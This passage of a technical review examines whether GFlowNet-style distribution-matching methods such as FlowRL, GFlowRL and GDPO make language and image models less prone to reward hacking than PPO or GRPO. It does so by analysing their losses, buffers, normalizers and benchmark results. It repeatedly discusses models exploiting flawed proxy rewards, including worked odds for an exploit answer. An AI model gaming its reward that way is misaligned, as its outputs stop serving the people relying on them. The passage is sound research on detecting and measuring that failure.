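| Training | 10 labeled examples | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3% | 69.1% | 89.7% |
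| GFlowNet, filled buffer | 71.4% | 81.1% | 87.7% |
| GFlowNet, empty buffer | 64.7% | 68.7% | 77.0% |

With 10 or 20 labeled examples, the GFlowNet's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared when the buffer started empty. *GFlowPO* (2026), which trains a model to write prompts for another model, also reports higher average accuracy when the buffer is filled before training, even with the same total number of sampled prompts.

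The clearest test of the buffer's role comes from Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24, a task for which they could list every correct expression. They compared two buffers, using the trajectory balance loss and the same target in both runs. With a standard buffer that favors high rewards, nearly every output was correct, but the model produced only about five different expressions. With a buffer drawn from the complete list, it produced about 5,200, or 81% of all the correct ones.

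The model trained with the loss that Hu and colleagues used reached 23% accuracy with the standard buffer and under 1% with the complete list, because it learned to make stopping extremely unlikely. PPO and GRPO, which had no buffer, were right in at most 0.3% of their outputs, although the task score was exact. A low score for PPO on arithmetic may therefore reflect a failure to find correct answers, and is not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

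### Unequal optimization pressure

Hu and colleagues did not match β between the two methods, so even without the demonstrations the comparison would be hard to interpret. They ran PPO from a standard library with an adaptive KL penalty, which the program adjusts during training. Its initial weight was 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5. What that means for the target depends on whether PPO's reward was R or log R, and the paper doesn't specify which:

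- If it was log R, PPO's optimum at the initial weight would be proportional to π0 · R⁵, compared with R² for the GFlowNet. The reward alone would favor "7 − 5 +" over the correct steps by about 500 trillion to 1.
- If it was R itself, the two rewards would be 0.30 and 0.0003, and the same penalty would change the odds between them by a factor of only about four.

The three pairs of scores are the only proxy rewards published for the two methods. In each pair, PPO's output has the higher score but the GFlowNet's output has the right answer, as one would expect if PPO had optimized the flawed reward more strongly. Without averages over the test set or either model's KL divergence from the original GPT-J, we can't tell how much more strongly. A PPO model with less training might also have repeated the question less often.

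### The GFlowNet's own mistakes

The GFlowNet still gave wrong answers to about a quarter of the four-number questions and more than half of the five-number ones. For 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, it wrote "7 + 3 = 10, 10 − 9 = 1, 1 + 4 = 5". The calculator's results were correct, but the model had left out the final 9, so it got 5 instead of 14. In other cases it copied a number wrongly or changed a minus sign to a plus.

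Hu and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives such near misses the same high score as correct reasoning, so the GFlowNet learns to produce them as well. If they are right, the GFlowNet is reproducing the reward model's mistakes. If one correct solution and nine near misses all had the same R, an exact sampler would choose the correct one 10% of the time at any temperature.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model had not learned to keep track of longer problems, which would also make it drop numbers and mix up signs, whatever the reward. All three printed errors come from questions with five numbers, and the model had trained only on questions with three or four. The appendix gives no reward scores for the wrong solutions, so readers can't use it to tell the two explanations apart.

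Hu and colleagues propose better and perhaps larger reward models as a remedy. They had already needed to improve the reward in another experiment, where a model filled in the missing sentence of a short story. None of the pretrained models they tried gave plausible stories a high likelihood, so they first fine-tuned the reward model on the whole story collection. They are also more cautious in their list of limitations than in their claim about robustness. There they acknowledge that the method does not address miscalibration in the underlying language model, which supplied the reward in these experiments.

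## What do later distribution-matching systems show about reward hacking?

Later distribution-matching systems score higher on mathematics and code than their reinforcement-learning baselines and give more varied answers, but no experiment shows that they hack rewards less. Most of the experiments measure quality with the same kind of score used in training. The training losses of the two largest projects, FlowRL and GFlowRL, also suggest that these systems behave much more like reward maximizers than like samplers that only mildly favor high-reward answers.

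### Accuracy and variety

Zhu and colleagues used FlowRL to train models on math problems, where the reward was for the right final answer, and on programming problems, where it was based on tests. They compared FlowRL with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, which maximize reward. *GFlowRL*, which Microsoft researchers published in July 2026, simplifies the method and extends it to a model with 235 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

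| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 74.5% | 75.8% | – | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 81.3% | 82.4% | – | did not converge | 83.4% |

A 7-billion-parameter model's rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces rose from 887 to 1,314 with GRPO, 1,403 with PPO, 1,549 with FlowRL and 1,646 with GFlowRL. FlowRL also matched or beat its baselines on MMLU and GPQA, two question sets that go beyond mathematics, so its math training did not obviously weaken other skills.

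The benchmarks use new problems but the same kind of check as the reward. If a model reaches a correct answer by guessing or through faulty steps, it earns the reward in training and is marked correct on the benchmark, so researchers couldn't detect the problem from either score.

Some of the baselines show signs of harm. GRPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 4.6% to 23.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%. REINFORCE++ lowered accuracy on both Minerva and MATH-500. FlowRL improved on all six benchmarks, but so did PPO, at both model sizes. Maximizing reward therefore doesn't explain the drops alone. They could come from a loss of skill or just from a change in how the model formats its answers.

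The evidence for variety is stronger. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of each method's solutions to AIME problems on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GRPO 1.2, PPO 1.3 and FlowRL 2.3. Human raters ranked the methods in the same order. In a similar test, *GFlowRL* reports 2.6 for FlowRL and 3.9 for its own method. However, FlowRL solved the AIME problems only about 13% of the time, so most of the solutions compared were wrong, and their variety may reflect different mistakes rather than many valid lines of reasoning.

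There is also reason for caution about GFlowRL's lead on the two smaller models. The GFlowRL paper's scores for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL match those of Zhu and colleagues on every benchmark, which suggests that they come from the earlier runs. Those runs drew 8 answers per problem during training, while the GFlowRL paper lists 16 for its own method. The two papers also list different sampling settings for the tests.

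### A target close to a maximizer's

FlowRL's loss, as Zhu and colleagues give it, squares the expression

log Z + (1/|y|) · log π(y) − β · r̂(y) − (1/|y|) · log π0(y)

and multiplies the result by a weight that corrects for slightly outdated samples. The normalized reward r̂ is the reward minus the average for the group of answers to the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. As noted earlier, dividing the log-probabilities by the answer's length |y| makes that length multiply the reward in the exact solution. If every answer has the same length L, the log Z term is also the same for all of them, so the policy with zero loss is proportional to

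π0(y) · exp(L · β · r̂(y))

This is a tilted distribution whose inverse temperature is L · β instead of β. *GFlowRL* derives the same result for its own loss in an appendix. FlowRL's answers averaged about 2,000 tokens after 100 training steps, so with β = 15, the effective inverse temperature L · β is about 30,000. That corresponds to a KL penalty weight of about 0.00003.

When the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by at least two standard deviations within a group. The target therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by at least e⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. A model that matched this target would, in practice, never give an answer the checker rejects. Among accepted answers of equal length, it would keep the reference policy's odds, as a maximizer does when several answers tie for the top score.

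Accepted answers of different lengths don't keep the odds they had under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives accepted answers of 100 tokens 25% of the time, accepted answers of 1,000 tokens 25% of the time, and rejected answers the other 50%. At zero loss, the long answers would have 72% of the probability and the short ones 28%. FlowRL's answers grew longer than GRPO's, which averaged about 1,200 tokens at the same stage. But this may be because longer reasoning helped to solve the problems.

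Normalizing within groups also sharpens the target in another way when rewards are graded. In the earlier three-class example, an exploit that scored 0.801 against 0.8 for good answers gained only 2% in relative odds at β = 20. Suppose instead that a group contains seven good answers scoring 0.8 and one exploit scoring 0.801. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns the 0.001 difference into a difference of about 3. At β = 15, the exploit's relative odds would grow by a factor of more than e⁴⁰, even before the adjustment for length. Normalization therefore removes the sampler's tolerance of small scoring errors, one of its few clear advantages over a pure maximizer.

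The length adjustment also weakens the protection against long gibberish. If the reference policy assigns each token of a string a probability of one in a thousand, the string becomes less likely as it gets longer, but its reward also gets more weight. At any length, the string would be as likely as good answers of the same length if its reward were 0.46 standard deviations higher than theirs.

### How close training gets to the target

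Those calculations describe the exact solution, and real training can stop far from it. FlowRL learns log Z with a small network, and according to *GFlowRL*, the learned values have a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. If half the answers in a problem's group are right, r̂ is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and log Z would have to be almost exactly 15 at zero loss. With log Z near 0.5 and a policy still close to the reference policy, the expression inside the square is about −14.5 for right answers and +15.5 for wrong ones.

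In that situation, FlowRL's updates point in nearly the same direction as GRPO's. On fresh samples and without a KL penalty, GRPO multiplies (1/|y|) · ∇log π(y) by the normalized reward r̂(y). FlowRL multiplies the same quantity by

2 · [β · r̂(y) − log Z − (1/|y|) · log(π(y)/π0(y))]

The first term in the brackets is typically about 15 in size. The last term, which pulls the model back toward its reference policy, is an average over tokens and starts at zero. The two updates therefore start out almost the same, apart from their overall scale. This comparison is derived from the published losses, not from an experiment, and ignores the noise in real training. FlowRL's typical gradient norm was about 1,100, compared with 0.2 for GRPO.

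#### Replacing the normalizer with noise

The researchers behind *GFlowRL* tested whether the learned log Z matters by replacing it with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the network. This is what the calculation above would predict, because noise of size 1 makes little difference next to reward terms of size 15. An error in log Z also nearly cancels out when averaged over fresh samples. (Dividing by length makes the cancellation inexact.)

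For the 32-billion-parameter model, however, using a random normalizer lowered FlowRL's accuracy from 48.4% to 44.7%. This version still beat both GRPO and PPO.

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the normalizer. When they removed it, accuracy fell from 15.4% to 9.8% on AIME 2024 and from 10.8% to 4.6% on AIME 2025, and replacing it with a constant did even worse. But each test has only 30 problems, so each drop is fewer than two problems. *GFlowRL* also found that a constant works badly, with an average of 25.3% over all six benchmarks. The two papers disagree about whether the network learns anything useful.

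If the normalizer is random, the loss no longer specifies a consistent distribution for each prompt. FlowRL keeps most of its advantage over GRPO under this change, so that part of the advantage can't depend much on matching such a distribution accurately. A learned normalizer may still help somewhat, given the drop at 32 billion parameters.

A synthetic test supports the same conclusion. Its target was a mixture of three clusters in 100 dimensions. After 100 steps, GRPO fitted the target best. After 500 steps, it had collapsed onto one cluster, while FlowRL's samples were still close to uniform and GFlowRL had begun to cover several clusters. Language-model runs usually last a few hundred steps, so FlowRL beat GRPO on mathematics in a run that would have been too short for FlowRL to match this much simpler target.

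#### Where else the gains could come from

Part of FlowRL's advantage probably comes from how it handles outdated samples, because removing its importance weights left it well below GRPO.

GFlowRL replaces the normalizer network with an average over the answers already drawn for each problem. This average works much like the group average that GRPO subtracts from its rewards, as the paper notes. The change made training much steadier. FlowRL's gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's never rose above 6.2.

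Most of GFlowRL's advantage over FlowRL on the 7-billion-parameter model, however, depends on a separate limit on how strongly any one answer can affect an update. Without that limit, average accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL. The limit applies to the gap between an answer's current probability and its target, and the paper lists clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. With 16 answers per problem, β = 8 and rewards of 0 or 1, every answer in a group with both correct and incorrect answers starts at least 0.5 from the group average. If the listed bounds are the ones that limit the gap, nearly every answer in such a group exceeds them early in training.

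The update would then raise the probability of right answers with one fixed strength and lower that of wrong answers with another. It would hardly depend on β, on the size of the reward difference, or on the distance from the reference policy. This fits the measured effect of β. Average accuracy after 100 steps stayed between 37.2% and 38.2% for β values from 1 to 10, and was 36.4% at 15.

GFlowRL also trained stably on a task with noisy, sparse rewards, where FlowRL failed to converge. But a method that tolerates noise may still exploit a reward that consistently favors the wrong outputs.

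### When trained samplers collapse

A loss that targets a broad distribution can still produce a narrow one. When Zhu and colleagues removed the division by length from FlowRL, the average answer fell from 1,827 tokens at step 10 to 9 tokens at step 50, too short for a worked solution. The division that makes the exact target so sharp therefore also keeps training stable, and anyone who removed it to get a less sharp sampler would need another way to control the gradients.

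In Wang, Lu and Wang's experiment with expressions equal to 24, the model collapsed in a different way. A narrow store of past outputs left it with only a handful of correct expressions. A sampler can therefore settle on a few exploits, as a maximizer does, even when the distribution it is meant to match includes many good answers.

### Preference tuning

Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) built an earlier system, GDPO, that trains directly on human preferences by applying a GFlowNet loss to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They mainly compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. They argued that DPO fits the preference data too closely and picks up human biases from it. GDPO's reward combines the reference model's probability for each token with a term that favors the preferred answer. Another term rewards stopping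 at suitable points, because answers could otherwise end abruptly.

The researchers trained models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization. GPT-4 then compared the models' outputs with reference answers from the datasets. To measure diversity, the researchers used a separate language model to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. The dialogue results, with standard errors for the win rates, were:

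| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8% ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7% ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6% ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7% ± 9.0 | 69.0 |

GDPO's gain in diversity is large, and DPO could not match it at a higher sampling temperature. The effect on quality is unclear. GDPO's win rate is 8.1 points lower than DPO's at the same temperature, but this difference is smaller than GDPO's standard error. GDPO did worse on summarization, where Kwon and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than diversity.

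GPT-4's judgments are separate from the training reward, so this experiment measures something closer to true quality, but only at the end of training. The win rate could be lower because the model exploited errors in the preference data, learned too little, or spread probability over weaker answers, and a single measurement isn't enough to determine which.

The comparison is also not between a sampler and a pure maximizer, because DPO solves the KL-penalized objective, whose optimum is a tilted distribution. Both methods learn from stored answers instead of searching for new high-scoring ones, so the experiment puts little pressure on either to discover exploits.

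### Image generators

Research on image generators has examined reward hacking more directly, and has also found close links between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning. These generators start from random noise and remove it in a series of steps. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, showed that many methods for training them on rewards share one loss. At each step, the loss pulls the model's correction toward

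original model's correction + an estimated push toward higher reward

Some methods, including PPO, GRPO and Residual ∇-DB, add a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. Residual ∇-DB comes from work on gradient-informed GFlowNets, which use the direction in which the reward increases as well as its value. For PPO and GRPO, the result relies on an approximation that is accurate when each update is very small. In the theory behind the shared loss, the ideal push leads to the tilted distribution.

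The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that push. Residual ∇-DB, the GFlowNet method, looks one step ahead, predicts the finished image from there and calculates how the reward would change. At the early, noisy steps, this estimate is badly biased because the prediction is poor. PPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning methods, score finished images instead, which gives an unbiased estimate with more random error. The GFlowNet method is therefore more biased during those steps, even though reinforcement learning is the approach usually described as ignoring the full distribution.

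Residual ∇-DB includes a small network that is supposed to correct the bias, but Lee and colleagues found its effect negligible. FlowRL's normalizer also contributed little in practice, although the theory calls for both components.

Earlier tests had hidden the bias because they mostly rewarded attractive images and used prompts that made few demands on the content. When Lee and colleagues switched to prompts for which the reward also depended on showing the right things, the original designs did much worse. They then redesigned the methods to use the reward's gradient at the finished image and to train harder on the early steps. The reward rose much faster, while the model moved about as far from the original as it had before.

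A good balance between reward and distance doesn't rule out reward hacking, as the KL-penalty runs by Gao and colleagues illustrate. Lee and colleagues ran additional evaluations, which suggest that their improvements didn't come from more aggressive hacking. But they write that their redesigns "do not eliminate reward hacking" and that the evaluations don't establish robustness to a misspecified reward.

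The *GARDO* experiment on drawing legible text is a clearer test because it compared the proxy reward with a separate preference score. However, its two matched runs differed in whether they had a KL penalty, not in whether they used a GFlowNet.

### No direct comparison for language models

Gao and colleagues tracked proxy reward against a gold reward for PPO and best-of-n. No published study appears to have done the same for two language models, one tuned with a GFlowNet loss and the other with a matched reward-maximizing method. The evaluation of each later system omits a different part of this comparison.

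| Work | Training reward | Main baselines | Quality measured apart from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Correct answers, passed tests | REINFORCE++, PPO, GRPO | No, the same kind of check on new problems |
| *GFlowRL* | Correct answers, passed tests | The same three and FlowRL | No, the same kind of check on new problems |
| Kwon and colleagues | Preference pairs and reference likelihood | DPO and other preference methods | Yes, by GPT-4, but only after training |
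| Lee and colleagues | Scores for images | Earlier image-training methods | In part, but not as a test of robustness to flawed rewards |

Math problems with an exact answer checker are also unlikely to reveal a difference in reward hacking. If the checker rarely makes mistakes, there is little to exploit, whether a model is trained to maximize reward or to sample in proportion to it. These experiments therefore can't show whether FlowRL and GFlowRL would do better than GRPO under a flawed reward model or just as badly.
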